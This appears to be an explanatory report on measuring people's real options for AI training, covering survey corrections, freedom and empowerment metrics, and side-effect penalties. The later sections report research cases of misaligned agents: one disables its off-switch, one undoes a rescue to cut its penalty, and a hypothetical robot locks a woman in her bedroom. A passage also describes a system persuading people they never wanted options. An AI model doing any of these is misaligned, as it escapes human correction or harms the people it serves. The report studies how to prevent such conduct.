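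Adaptation would produce this pattern, but the evidence is not conclusive. Only 1.8% of the respondents were poor in all five years. The paper also reports the 0.6% effect as statistically significant, which is implausible for a sample of this size, so its significance tests probably overstate how precise the results are. People who have been poor for years may also have found cheaper ways to live and so miss some items less than the newly poor do.

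One measure in the same study showed no sign of adaptation. It weighted each item that people could not afford by the share of the public who considered it necessary. The researchers suggest that people find it harder to get used to lacking something that nearly everyone regards as essential. When they used the same items without the weights, the results did show adaptation.

McKnight and colleagues also conclude that people underreport what they cannot afford because they adapt to going without, and recommend research that could lead to counting the lack of more items as deprivation, whatever reason people give. This would make sense for a warm home, which few people would turn down as a matter of taste, but not for singing in a choir, because everyone who dislikes singing would count as deprived.

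### The case for believing people who say no

Nobody can tell from an answer alone whether a preference is adaptive. Sen's religious man who fasts and a poor man who has lost hope of a proper meal might both say they don't want dinner. The Swiss results are averages, so they don't identify anyone whose answer was wrong. A developer who overrode every "I don't want it" would insult many people who meant it.

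The philosopher H. E. Baber argued in *Adaptive Preference* (2007) that many supposed cases of adaptive preference involve people making the best of bad options. A woman who accepts low pay because she has no better offer may still prefer high pay. If so, she needs a better offer, and nothing is wrong with her preferences.

Ignoring refusals would also be convenient for a company selling a product. Its assistant could keep recommending the product to someone who had said no, on the theory that she didn't know what she really wanted.

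Believing every answer is also risky if the answers are used for training. A system rewarded when fewer people report being held back can increase its reward by finding them more options or by persuading them that they never wanted the options they lack. Developers can guard against such persuasion by having separate software ask the questions and by checking what people can actually do as well as what they say.

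A reasonable compromise is to respect each person's refusal in decisions about her and correct only the estimate for the group, which can guide decisions about which options to supply. The assistant can ask the person again after a long time or when her circumstances change.

### Correcting the answers with an offer

Suppose 100 people went without an option. When a developer asks why, 40 say they could not have it and 60 say they did not want it. The developer then offers the option, with practical help, to a random sample of the 60, and 25% accept. If the sample is representative, 15 of the 60 would accept, so the estimate of people held back moves from 40 towards

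40 + 0.25 × 60 = 55

The correction is only informative if the sample is large enough. If these figures describe a large population and the developer makes the offer to only 20 people, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be from 11% to 47%, which puts the estimate between 47 and 68. With offers to 200 people, the estimate would be between 52 and 59.

Even a precise acceptance rate does not prove that the people who accepted had been held back before. A free class with someone to fill in the form is a better deal than the class they turned down. Some people could have paid the normal price but did not think the class was worth it. Others may accept out of politeness, or become interested only when they hear about the offer.

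The developer can estimate how much of the acceptance is due to the offer itself by making the same offer to people who clearly could have taken the option earlier and declined it. Suppose 10% of them accept. The corrected estimate is then

40 + (0.25 − 0.10) × 60 = 49

This assumes that the offer is equally persuasive to both groups, which may not be true.

The estimate of 55 could also be too low. Some of the 45 who would refuse may face a barrier that the help did not remove, and others may have given up on the option so completely that one offer doesn't change their minds. More intensive help might reach some of them, as it did many reluctant families in the Seattle housing trial. Some of the original 40 may have said "I can't" because it is more polite than "I'm not interested", so it is worth offering the option to a sample of them too.

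For training, the developer can give each "did not want it" answer a probability that the person was held back. This probability is 25% if the developer takes acceptance at face value, or 15% after the second correction. The developer should not relabel 15 particular people instead.

### What AI products have asked their users

Some AI products already ask people what they want, usually to improve recommendations. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us About Building* (Higley, Burke and colleagues, 2025) describes POPROX, a news recommender that US academics built for research. Since January 2025, it has emailed subscribers a daily selection of Associated Press articles. Many subscribers read only the headlines, so their clicks do not show whether they were satisfied.

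POPROX therefore sends a short survey each week, in a five-week cycle. The first four weeks cover how readers see the recommendations, what their experience was like and whether the news met their needs, and the fifth covers personal characteristics. Each topic gets one question to save time. A developer could use one week of such a cycle to ask what people had wanted to read but could not find. But very few subscribers answered the surveys, and POPROX's builders are considering paying people to respond.

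Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, built RED-REC to suggest answers to people who are bored with their feed but can't say what they would prefer. After a user scrolls through about 20 posts, a button appears. If she taps it, an AI describes her feed and suggests three or four directions, such as more travel posts or a complete surprise. It asks at most one further question, then gradually mixes in new posts.

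The researchers tested RED-REC with 28 people, using feeds in which about 80% of posts came from only two or three categories. Half used RED-REC, and the other half had a chat box with the same language model, which responded only when they wrote to it. Only seven of those 14 opened the chat in the first five minutes. Of the other seven, four said they didn't know what to say and three hadn't noticed the icon. RED-REC users looked at posts from 7.4 categories on average, compared with 4.1 in the chat group.

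This does not show that RED-REC users wanted all those categories, because the system itself put new ones into their feeds. They looked at the new posts for about twice as long as at the old ones, but that could reflect novelty as much as interest. RED-REC also differed from the chat box in several ways, so the test can't show whether the description, the suggestions or the follow-up question helped most.

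The largest recent study, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* (March 2026), reports on interviews with 80,508 users of its Claude models in 159 countries. Over one week in December 2025, an AI interviewer asked them, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" and adapted its follow-up questions to their answers. Claude then sorted each person's main wish into a category. The largest group, 18.8%, wanted to do better or more meaningful work.

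The follow-up questions often revealed a different goal. Many people began by talking about productivity, but when the interviewer asked what that would make possible, some said they wanted more time with their families. In the end, 11.1% fell into a category for freeing up time. The second answer is more useful for an availability record than the first. Automated email is a tool, while having dinner with one's family is a functioning that the person may lack the real freedom to achieve for reasons unrelated to email.

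Anthropic asked people what they hoped AI would do. It did not ask which options they lacked, so someone whose main problem was the lack of a bus service might never have mentioned it. The interviewees were also active users who had already found AI useful.

### Fixed lists and open questions

Fixed lists are quick to answer and use the same labels for everyone, which makes it easy to compare groups or years. But the results depend on which items are listed. When the European Union replaced its nine-item list with the current 13 items, it also changed the threshold, and the group of people who counted as deprived changed. In 2019 data from 21 countries, only 57% of people deprived on either the old or new indicator were deprived on both.

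Open questions can reveal options that nobody thought to list, as in the experiment on job values that Salganik and Levy describe. But someone has to sort the replies into categories, and any sorting errors will enter the training data. Putting each person in a single category, as Anthropic did with people's wishes, also hides any other wishes that person mentioned.

A recommender may be unable to use an open answer. POPROX subscribers rate their interest in 14 broad topics. Higley and colleagues would like to let people name places or public figures too, but expect that linking those names to descriptions the system can use would take a lot of work.

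Open questions and fixed lists work well together. The British researchers used focus groups to help choose the items for a fixed list. An AI developer could use open answers in the same way, adding common ones to the list every few months. In a single conversation, the better order depends on the purpose. Suggestions help people get started. In the first round, 13 of the 14 RED-REC users only clicked on options, while four of the nine who came back for a third round typed their own requests. To measure what people want, though, it is better to ask the open question first and show suggestions afterwards, because suggestions people have already seen can influence their answers.

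### Missing options, missing people and time

People cannot ask for options they don't know about. One person Xie and Qi interviewed said she couldn't search for a hobby she had never heard of. Suggestions can help, but they also steer the answers. Someone who picks travel from a list of three might have picked gardening if it had been listed. Xie and Qi therefore gave RED-REC and the chat box to different people, because someone who had read the AI's description of her feed could no longer answer as if she hadn't.

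A list of suggested answers is itself a menu, so the developer should log it. By varying the suggestions at random, the developer can compare how often people ask for gardening when it is suggested and when it isn't. The difference shows how much the suggestion matters, but not whether it reminded people of an existing wish or gave them a new one.

People who answer may also differ from those who don't. Suppose 1,000 users receive a question, 50 reply, and 20 of those say they were held back. That is 40% of the replies, but the share among all 1,000 could be anywhere from 2% to 97%, depending on the other 950. The replies could easily undercount people who were held back, because someone with two jobs may have no time for either the class or the survey. Asking more people in the same way doesn't solve this. A developer can pay a random group to answer and check whether their replies differ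 from those of the volunteers.

McKnight and colleagues suspect parents may be more likely than children to say a child doesn't want or need something the family can't afford. They recommend research into asking children aged 11 and over directly. An AI agent that fills in a form for its user could also wrongly report that the user doesn't want something they can't have, so the record should show who answered.

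Every question also takes people's time, and those who tire of answering may stop. An assistant with 100,000 users could ask each user about one untaken option a month. If 3% replied, the developer would have 3,000 answers. Split evenly across 40 options, they would give 75 answers per option, enough to estimate the share of people held back to within about 11 percentage points, ignoring any bias in who replies. Asking about only ten options would narrow the margin to about 6 points without asking anyone a second question.

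## Turning a set of options into a number

Logs, experiments and surveys produce lists of what people could and could not do. A learning system adjusts its behaviour to raise or lower a number, so to train one on these lists, a developer has to score each set of options by how much it is worth.

Some sets of options can be compared without a number. If a woman can attend every class her neighbour can, and one more, she has the larger set. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and freedom in mechanisms*, find this kind of comparison very compelling but point out that it is often impossible, because each set contains something the other lacks. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, imagines a town that can afford either a swimming pool or a bus line to a nearby city. Each would open up different things for different people, so the town needs some measure to choose between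 them.

The main scores disagree even on very small cases. Suppose a woman is free on Tuesday evening and will not stay at home. Her options might be any of these:

- One class: a guaranteed place in a pottery class.
- Two classes: a guaranteed place in pottery or in a choir, whichever she picks.
- A duplicate: a guaranteed place in either of two identical pottery classes in different rooms.
- Two draws: she enters one of two draws. The first puts her in pottery or the choir on the toss of a coin, and the second puts her in Spanish or chess in the same way.

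### Counting the options

Economists who study freedom of choice often start from a ranking of option sets, in which one set ranks at least as high as another if it offers at least as much freedom. Ryan (2012) explains in *Freedom* that they state axioms the ranking should satisfy and then work out which simple rule produces it.

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) proposed three axioms. In plain words:

1. Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom, because neither offers a choice.
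2. A set of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

They proved that a ranking that satisfies all three axioms must simply count the options, a principle they called naive. For sets of two, the argument starts from the first axiom, by which pottery alone ties with chess alone. Adding the choir to both preserves the tie, by the third axiom, so pottery and choir tie with chess and choir. Choir alone also ties with Spanish alone, so adding chess to both makes chess and choir tie with chess and Spanish. Every pair therefore ties with every other pair. The same steps work for larger sets, and the second axiom ranks larger sets above smaller ones.

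When options are simply counted, a near-copy counts as much as a real alternative. Basteck and Lojkine recall an example from Pattanaik and Xu's paper, in which someone who can already travel in a blue car gains the option of a red one. Under the axioms, the red car is worth exactly as much to her as a train. In the Tuesday example, the set with the duplicate scores 2, the same as the set with two different classes. Fayard, Pirlot and Tsoukiàs (2025), in *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective value*, compare ten ways of walking to work with one way of walking and one of cycling. The first set scores 10 and the second scores 2, although the second is more varied. A set can also be long and varied but contain only poor options.

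Pattanaik and Xu addressed this problem in later work by adding a separate measure of how similar the options are. Basteck and Lojkine instead treat two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under any preferences she might turn out to have. The two pottery rooms then count as one option, unless she might care that one of them has a window. This method still requires someone to decide which preferences are possible.

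Fayard and colleagues also drop any option that is no better than another in any respect and worse in at least one. Their example is travelling to work on one leg, which adds nothing for a person who can walk. This is sensible if the developer has listed every aspect of life that matters. If the list covers cost and travel time but leaves out companionship, a choir that is more expensive and further away than a pottery class will be dropped, even though the person may have wanted to sing with others.

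### The value of flexibility

Another approach values options by how useful they may turn out to be. Fayard and colleagues trace it to the economist David Kreps, who argued in 1979 that a larger set helps people adapt when they don't yet know what they will want.

Suppose the woman is equally likely to want pottery or the choir when Tuesday comes. The class she wants will be worth 10 to her and any other class 0. The score of a set M is the value of its best option, averaged over the things she may come to want:

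V(M) = Σ p(w) × (value of the best option in M if she wants w)

Here p(w) is the probability of each want. The four cases come out as follows:

- One class: ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5
- Two classes: ½ × 10 + ½ × 10 = 10
- A duplicate: 5, because a second pottery class is useless whenever the first one is
- Two draws: 5, because she enters the first draw and gets the class she wants half the time

The formula handles copies without any measure of similarity. It also shows when counting options is reasonable. If there are 40 possible classes and each is equally likely to be her favourite, a menu of two has a 2 in 40 chance of including it, and a menu of four has twice that chance. Basteck and Lojkine prove more generally that when every ranking of the outcomes is equally likely, a longer menu gives a person better odds of an outcome she ranks highly. Counting is therefore a fair measure of flexibility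 when a person's wants are completely unknown and the list contains no copies.

The flexibility score requires much more knowledge than a count does. The developer needs a list of the things a person may come to want, a probability for each, and values on a common scale. The probabilities strongly affect the score. If the system assigns a 90% probability to her wanting pottery, pottery alone scores 9 and the choir adds only 1. If it assigns 100%, the choir adds nothing, and the score is just the value of her best option. Parikh's model likewise values a person's capabilities by the best outcome she can bring about, so a new bus line is worth little or nothing to someone with a car.

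Scoring options by how much a person wants them is a problem when a system learns those wants from the person's choices. Suppose a woman can attend pottery classes or sing in a choir. The more pottery classes she attends, the higher the probability the system assigns to her preferring pottery, and the smaller the loss it records if the choir closes. An adaptive preference for pottery, meaning one she formed because her options were limited, would lower the choir's score in the same way.

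Some people also think freedom matters apart from preference. Fayard and colleagues describe a long tradition in which options have value whether or not anyone uses them. On this view, Sen's person who keeps A but loses B, C and D has lost something. Basteck and Lojkine give the example of a slave with a benevolent master. If the master always grants what the slave wants, a score based on satisfied wants doesn't reflect the slave's lack of freedom.

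Fayard and colleagues' method has an adjustable setting that compromises between counting only the best option and rewarding having many equally desirable options. It still needs a value for every option.

### Counting the states another agent can reach

Researchers who design scores for machines have often left out preferences because the machine has no information about them. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) wanted a software agent to help another agent without being given the other agent's goals. They reasoned that being able to reach many different situations is useful for almost any goal.

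Their simplest score is the number of states the other agent can reach within a set number of steps. A state is a complete description of the simulated world at one moment, such as where everyone is standing on a grid. The two classes score 2 and the two draws score 4. The duplicate also scores 2 if the simulation records which room she is in.

Franzmeyer and colleagues name two drawbacks. The count is impractical in large worlds, and it ignores probability, so a class with one free place and a million applicants counts as much as a guaranteed one. They therefore also used entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the agent's future state is:

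H = −Σ p(s) × log₂ p(s)

where p(s) is the probability that the agent ends up in state s. If the woman attends pottery and the choir equally often, the entropy is 1 bit. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to one evenly balanced yes-or-no question.

Entropy has a serious flaw as a measure of freedom, because it depends on what the person usually does. If she picks pottery nine times out of ten, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, although both classes are still open to her. A firm preference therefore looks like a shortage of options, as it does in a raw choice log. The plain count avoids this problem as long as she has some chance of picking each option.

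### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how strongly a person's own actions determine what happens next. Formally, it is the largest possible mutual information between her actions A and the later state S:

E = max [H(S) − H(S | A)]

The first term measures how unpredictable the later state is, and the second measures how unpredictable it remains to someone who knows what she did. The difference is the amount of unpredictability that her actions account for. The maximum is taken over every way she could mix her actions, so a firm preference for pottery no longer lowers the score.

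If she picks one of the two draws at random, all four classes are equally likely, so H(S) is 2 bits. Once we know which draw she entered, two classes remain possible, so H(S | A) is 1 bit. Her empowerment is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, the same as with two guaranteed classes. If the organisers assigned her to one of the four classes at random whatever she did, her empowerment would be 0.

Empowerment takes more information to calculate than entropy does. Franzmeyer and colleagues could estimate entropy by watching the other agent, but empowerment requires a list of everything that agent could do and a simulator to work out the results. In a world without chance, the two scores are equal for any given mix of actions.

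Empowerment is an awkward measure of a person's freedom for two reasons. It doesn't depend on whether she knows what her actions do, so two unlabelled buttons with different effects give her 1 bit even if she can only guess which is which. It also doesn't depend on goals, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* objects that this makes it unclear what empowerment means for what a person can attain.

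### Power as the number of goals within reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a score that does refer to goals, though not to the goals people actually have. It measures roughly how many different goals a person could attain. The calculation has five steps:

1. List the possible goals. Each goal is a set of states, such as all those in which she is singing in the choir on Tuesday. The list must be broad enough that whatever happens will fulfil at least one goal.
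2. For each goal g, estimate V(g), the probability that she would attain it if she were pursuing it.
3. Raise each probability to the power ζ (zeta), a number greater than 1.
4. Add up the results.
5. Take the logarithm to base 2, which gives a figure in bits.

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ

With ζ set to 2, the guaranteed classes and the draws now score differently:

- Two classes: log₂ (1² + 1²) = log₂ 2 = 1 bit
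- Two draws: log₂ (0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = log₂ 1 = 0 bits

With an exponent of 1, the four halves would add up to 2, so the draws would also score 1 bit. The higher exponent makes unreliable options count for less. Because of the logarithm, the scores of independent choices can be added. If she can choose between two classes on Tuesday and two on Thursday, she has four possible combinations, which is 2 bits, or 1 for each evening.

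This table sets the scores side by side:

| Score | One class | Two classes | Duplicate | Two draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of options | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 draws, or 4 classes |
| Flexibility | 5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Reachable states | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Empowerment | 0 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Heitzig and Potham's metric | 0 bits | 1 bit | 0 or 1 bit | 0 bits |

The last row has two entries for the duplicate because the answer depends on the list of goals, which now has the problem of copies that the list of options had. She gets 1 bit if "pottery in room 1" and "pottery in room 2" are separate goals, and 0 if the list has a single goal of doing pottery.

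*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, a later paper by Heitzig and Potham that draws on the capability approach, derives the same formula from axioms. They require, among other things, that goals she can't reach add nothing, that independent choices add up, and that reliable options count for more. The axioms imply the logarithm and an exponent above 1, but setting the exponent to exactly 2 is a separate choice.

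The later version always counts her current situation as fulfilling at least one goal, so her power can't fall below zero. If that goal is separate from the four classes, and we ignore a small discount for delay, the two draws score log₂ (1 + 1) = 1 bit and the two guaranteed classes score log₂ (1 + 2) = 1.58 bits. The guaranteed classes still score higher, but developers can't compare scores from systems that use different lists of goals.

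The preference for reliability disadvantages people whose options are nearly out of reach. Raising the probability of a goal from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the sum, whereas raising another from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A system that can make only small improvements will therefore get more reward for making what a wheelchair user can already do more reliable than for starting to make possible what she can't do. When the system can make large improvements, the less likely goal adds more. Raising the first goal from 10% to 100% adds 0.99, whereas raising the second from 80% to 100% adds 0.36.

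The metric also gives every goal on the list the same weight, so a choice of two wallpapers counts as much as a choice of two jobs. Heitzig and Potham suggest weighting goals by how likely people are to have them. The metric would then depend somewhat on guesses about what people want, as the flexibility score does.

### People who make mistakes

V(g) is the probability that a real person would reach the goal, given her habits, limited information and mistakes. Economists call these limits bounded rationality. Heitzig and Potham model it partly with the exponential formula that learners apply to menu logs, where a higher β means fewer mistakes.

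Suppose a person has two buttons, each of which makes a robot do a different task. If the buttons are labeled and she never presses the wrong one, she can attain either goal for certain and has 1 bit of power. If they are unlabeled, she has to guess, so she attains each goal with probability one half and her power is log₂ (2 × 0.5²) = −1 bit. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases.

An evening class will also have a low V if she has never heard of it or can't travel to it. This makes the metric a closer measure of real freedom than a count of the options that exist. But you can't tell from a low V which obstacle caused it, so the score can't replace an availability record.

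Mistakes also limit how many options are worth offering. If a menu has k options, each of which fulfils a different goal, the probability that she picks the one she is after is

V = e^β / (e^β + k − 1)

Adding options gives her more goals to aim for but makes each one easier to miss. Heitzig and Potham calculate that her power is highest when k is about (e^β − 1) / (ζ − 1). With β at 3 and ζ at 2, this comes to 19 options:

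| Options on the menu | Probability of getting the one she wants | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits |

A menu of 100 options is worse than a menu of five. But even at the best length, she misses what she wants almost half the time, and few people would call that menu well designed. A higher exponent makes the best menu shorter. At ζ = 3, the best length is nine or ten options, and she gets what she wants about 70% of the time.

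The estimate of β deserves as much care as the exponent. If β were 1 instead of 3, the best menu would have only two options. A system that underestimates people's ability to choose will therefore calculate that it should offer them fewer options.

### Sharing options between people

A system that serves many people needs a way to combine their scores. Adding up everyone's options would allow it to take most of one person's away as long as somebody else gained more. Heitzig and Potham avoid this by making each further bit of power count for less. Write X for the sum in the fourth step of their calculation, which is roughly the number of goals a person can attain. The system then tries to keep this total low:

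Σ 1 / X^ξ

summed over all the people it affects. The number ξ (xi) sets how much the system objects to inequality, and Heitzig and Potham set it to 1.

Suppose two people can each choose between two goals, so each contributes ½. If one of them loses an option, her contribution rises to 1. The other person's contribution can't fall by more than ½ however many options he gains, so his gains can't make up for her loss. Heitzig and Potham call this protecting a person's last binary choice. When people have more options, the system may trade one person's loss for another's gain. If someone with many options loses one, giving two more to another person with the same number is enough to make up for it, but someone who already has twice as many would have to gain at least five.

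With ξ at 1, the protection works only against one other person at a time. If two others each go from two goals to eight, their contributions fall by 0.75 in total, which outweighs the 0.5 that the first person lost. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives the general rule. Gains to k other people who start with one bit each can never justify taking someone's last bit if

k ≤ 2^ξ − 1

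Protecting one resident of a town of 100 against the other 99 would require a ξ of at least 6.6. Heitzig and Potham admit that such strong aversion to inequality may seem extreme, but defend it on the grounds that everyone has some minimal rights.

Giving one person a new option can also harm someone else. In one of Parikh's examples, Sona offers her car to Ravi for $600. It cost her $500 and is worth $900 to him, so the sale would gain him $300 and her $100. Then Ravi gets a gun and can take the car without paying. That is now his best outcome, which gains him $900 and loses Sona $500. Any score based only on Ravi would go up. In Heitzig and Potham's total, Sona's loss would count against Ravi's gain if her listed goals include keeping her car or being paid for it.

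Basteck and Lojkine distinguish a person's freedom (her influence over what happens to her) from her power over others (her influence over what happens to them). Scores based on states of the whole world mix the two. A landlord who can decide which of two tenants must leave gains 1 bit of empowerment if the state includes where the tenants live. A developer who wants to measure freedom should therefore include only the parts of the state that concern the person herself.

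### The cost of long menus

Reading a long list takes effort even for people who never make mistakes. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, model a shopper who tells an AI assistant something about what she wants, receives n recommendations and picks the best. She always finds it, but the search costs her

λ × log n

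where λ sets how tiring she finds it. They use the logarithm because log n is the amount of information she gains by finding out which of n equally promising items is best. Going from 5 items to 10 therefore costs her as much as going from 50 to 100.

When this penalty is subtracted from the flexibility score, adding a copy of an option lowers the score instead of leaving it unchanged. With natural logarithms and λ at 2, the two classes score 10 − 1.4 = 8.6. A single class scores 5, and adding a duplicate lowers that to 5 − 1.4 = 3.6.

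The best length depends on how much the assistant doesn't know. If each unstated preference, such as price or style, could take several values, the assistant needs an item for each combination, so the best length grows exponentially with the number of features that matter. Dong and colleagues report a best list of 15 items for 15 features and costs they consider plausible. Their growth rate of 0.15 per feature gives e^(0.15 × 15), or about 9, so the figure of 15 items is best treated as rough. The best list gets longer when the shopper finds it harder to explain what she wants.

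Dong and colleagues built a model of shopping and tested it mathematically, not with shoppers. In the model, the goal is a good purchase with little effort, and options have no value for their own sake. The model also assumes that effort grows logarithmically with the number of items, n. If each item took equal effort to read, total effort would rise in proportion to n, and long lists would be much harder to justify.

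A penalty for length belongs in the score of a menu, not the score of an option set. Residents of a city with 1,000 evening classes are no less free than residents of a city with ten, provided they have a decent way to search. If the penalty applied to the option set, a system could raise its score by getting classes closed. It is safer to penalize only the items on the screen and keep the other options available, for instance behind a button that shows more.

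| Score | What it needs to know | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Number of options | Which options exist and which are copies | How good or how reliable each option is |
| Flexibility | What people may come to want, how likely each want is, and what each option would be worth | Any value that options have apart from satisfying wants |
| Reachable states | Which states a person's behaviour could lead to | How likely each state is and whether she would care about the difference |
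| Empowerment | Everything she could do and what would follow | Her goals, and whether she knows what her actions do |
| Heitzig and Potham's metric | A list of possible goals and a model of how she would pursue each | Which goals she has and how much each matters to her |
| Flexibility minus the cost of a long menu | The same as flexibility, and how tiring she finds the search | Options that exist but are not on the menu |

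## Penalising a system that reduces people's options

A developer can discourage an AI system from taking away people's options by adding a penalty, which lowers the system's reward when its actions leave people with fewer options than they would otherwise have had. Logs, experiments and surveys help developers find out which options people have, but they do not stop a system from taking options away.

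The method comes from research on side effects, meaning damage that a system does because its goal doesn't mention the thing it damages. A robot whose only goal is to cross a room quickly has no reason to walk around a vase. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the remedy in this general form:

total reward = task reward − β × d(current state; baseline state)

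Here d measures how far the system has reduced the available options compared with a baseline, and the weight β sets how much that reduction counts relative to the task. Walking around the vase takes the robot a few extra seconds, so even a small penalty is enough to stop it from breaking the vase. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, and it will do so if the reward for the omelette is larger than the penalty, whereas a ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette.

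Anyone who uses this formula has to choose whose options count, which baseline to use and how large to make the weight. The first researchers counted the system's own options, so their version does little to protect people's freedom, but what they learned about baselines applies to every later version.

### Relative reachability

The simplest measure of damage is whether the system can still get back to the baseline state. After a robot has broken one vase it can't, so breaking a hundred more adds nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues instead average the loss over every state s in the set of possible states S:

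d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

R(x; s) is the reachability of s from x. The undiscounted version is the highest probability with which the system could ever get from x to s. The discounted version is also lower for states that take longer to reach. Taking the maximum with 0 means that newly reachable states don't reduce the penalty.

Suppose a room contains two vases. The room has four possible states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. At the start, the robot can reach all four. If it breaks the first vase, it can no longer reach the two states in which that vase is intact, so d = 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can no longer reach three of the states, so d = 3/4 = 0.75. The simpler measure gives 1 in both cases.

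Relative reachability compares options one at a time, so it also detects when one option replaces another. If someone loses the choir but gains a chess class, it counts the loss of the choir. A penalty on a fall in her total number of options would be zero, because she has as many as before. Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection to penalising a fall in empowerment.

### Attainable utility preservation

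A year later, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. In their method, attainable utility preservation, the developer gives the system a list of extra goals that it does not pursue. For each goal i, the system estimates Q_i(s, a), the total reward it could still collect under that goal if it took action a in state s and then did its best. The penalty adds up how far an action changes these estimates compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

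penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The system's reward for an action is then

R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

where R is the task reward and λ is the weight. The division stops the penalty from depending on the units of the extra goals.

For example, suppose three extra goals are worth 10, 8 and 2 if the system does nothing, and 10, 4 and 3 if it takes a certain action. The penalty is 0 + 4 + 1 = 5. Dividing by 20 gives 0.25, and multiplying by the researchers' default λ of 0.67 reduces the system's reward for the action by about 0.17.

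The extra goals can be arbitrary. Turner and colleagues generated 30 at random and found that as few as five could prevent side effects. They attribute this to overlap between goals. For example, breaking expensive factory equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers intended but failed to specify.

Unlike relative reachability, this penalty covers gains as well as losses. A system that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve almost any goal than if it had let people switch it off, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so.

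### Three baselines and their faults

The starting state is the most obvious baseline, but using it penalises the system for everything that changes afterwards, even changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a small restaurant where a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so an agent with this baseline took the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) reports a similar fault in a more complex environment, where an agent destroyed newly formed patterns because that brought the world closer to its initial layout. An assistant with this baseline might try to stop a pottery teacher from retiring, because her class would close.

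The inaction baseline avoids this by using the state the world would now be in if the system had never acted. But it can lead the system to undo its own good work. In another of Krakovna and colleagues' tests, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase fell and broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counted as a deviation at every later step. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. An assistant that had helped someone get a bus pass might let the pass lapse if it were penalised for increasing people's options as well as for reducing them.

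Turner and colleagues introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The system is penalised for a change only once, when it makes it, so it can't reduce its penalty by reversing a rescue. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses this baseline for an agent meant to be altruistic, and averages only the negative changes.

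The penalty can miss delayed effects. If a robot puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the breakage has become part of the baseline. The developer therefore has to simulate what would happen later, both after the action and after doing nothing, and compare the two.

Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for judging an agent's actions. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If it did nothing the car would crash, so the agent is not penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if people rely on an assistant to renew their library cards, the cards would lapse if it did nothing, so it is not penalised for an action that lets them lapse.

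### The 2019 comparison

Turner and colleagues tested both methods in five small grid worlds. To pass, an agent had to avoid a particular side effect and, where it was possible to do both, complete its task.

| Test | Side effect to avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | Attainable utility preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fail | Pass | Pass |
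| Damage | Bumping into a person who is pacing | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back on the belt | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The researchers also changed one part of their own method at a time. It failed Correction and Interference with the starting-state baseline, Offset with the inaction baseline, and Correction with a penalty on losses alone. The version that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed Correction because it did not anticipate the delayed effect of disabling the switch.

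Whether relative reachability fails the Offset test depends on how it is calculated. Turner and colleagues tested a discounted version with the inaction baseline. Once the vase is safe, the agent needs more steps to reach the states in which the vase is broken, so it receives a small penalty at every step until it puts the vase back. The undiscounted version gives no penalty, because the agent can still reach those states. Krakovna and colleagues found that this version passes, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge the result. In a revised version of their paper, Krakovna and colleagues also found that relative reachability passes with the stepwise baseline, even with discounting.

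Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. The comparison therefore supports those two design choices more strongly than it supports one method over the other.

### A robot that keeps the key

None of these tests measures what other people can still do. Suppose a woman shares a four-room flat with a cleaning robot. The robot locks her in the bedroom and keeps the key, because it cleans faster when she isn't walking around.

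To keep the arithmetic short, count only rooms. The robot could enter four rooms before and can enter four now, since it can unlock the door. Its relative reachability penalty is

(0 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0

The woman could enter four rooms and can now enter one. A penalty on her reach would be

(0 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.75

Discounting hardly changes this. If unlocking the door takes the robot one extra step and each step reduces reachability by 1%, its own penalty rises from 0 to about 0.0025. Adding the woman's position to the description of the world doesn't solve the problem either. The robot can still bring about the state "she is in the kitchen" by letting her out, so that state remains within its reach even though she can't bring it about herself.

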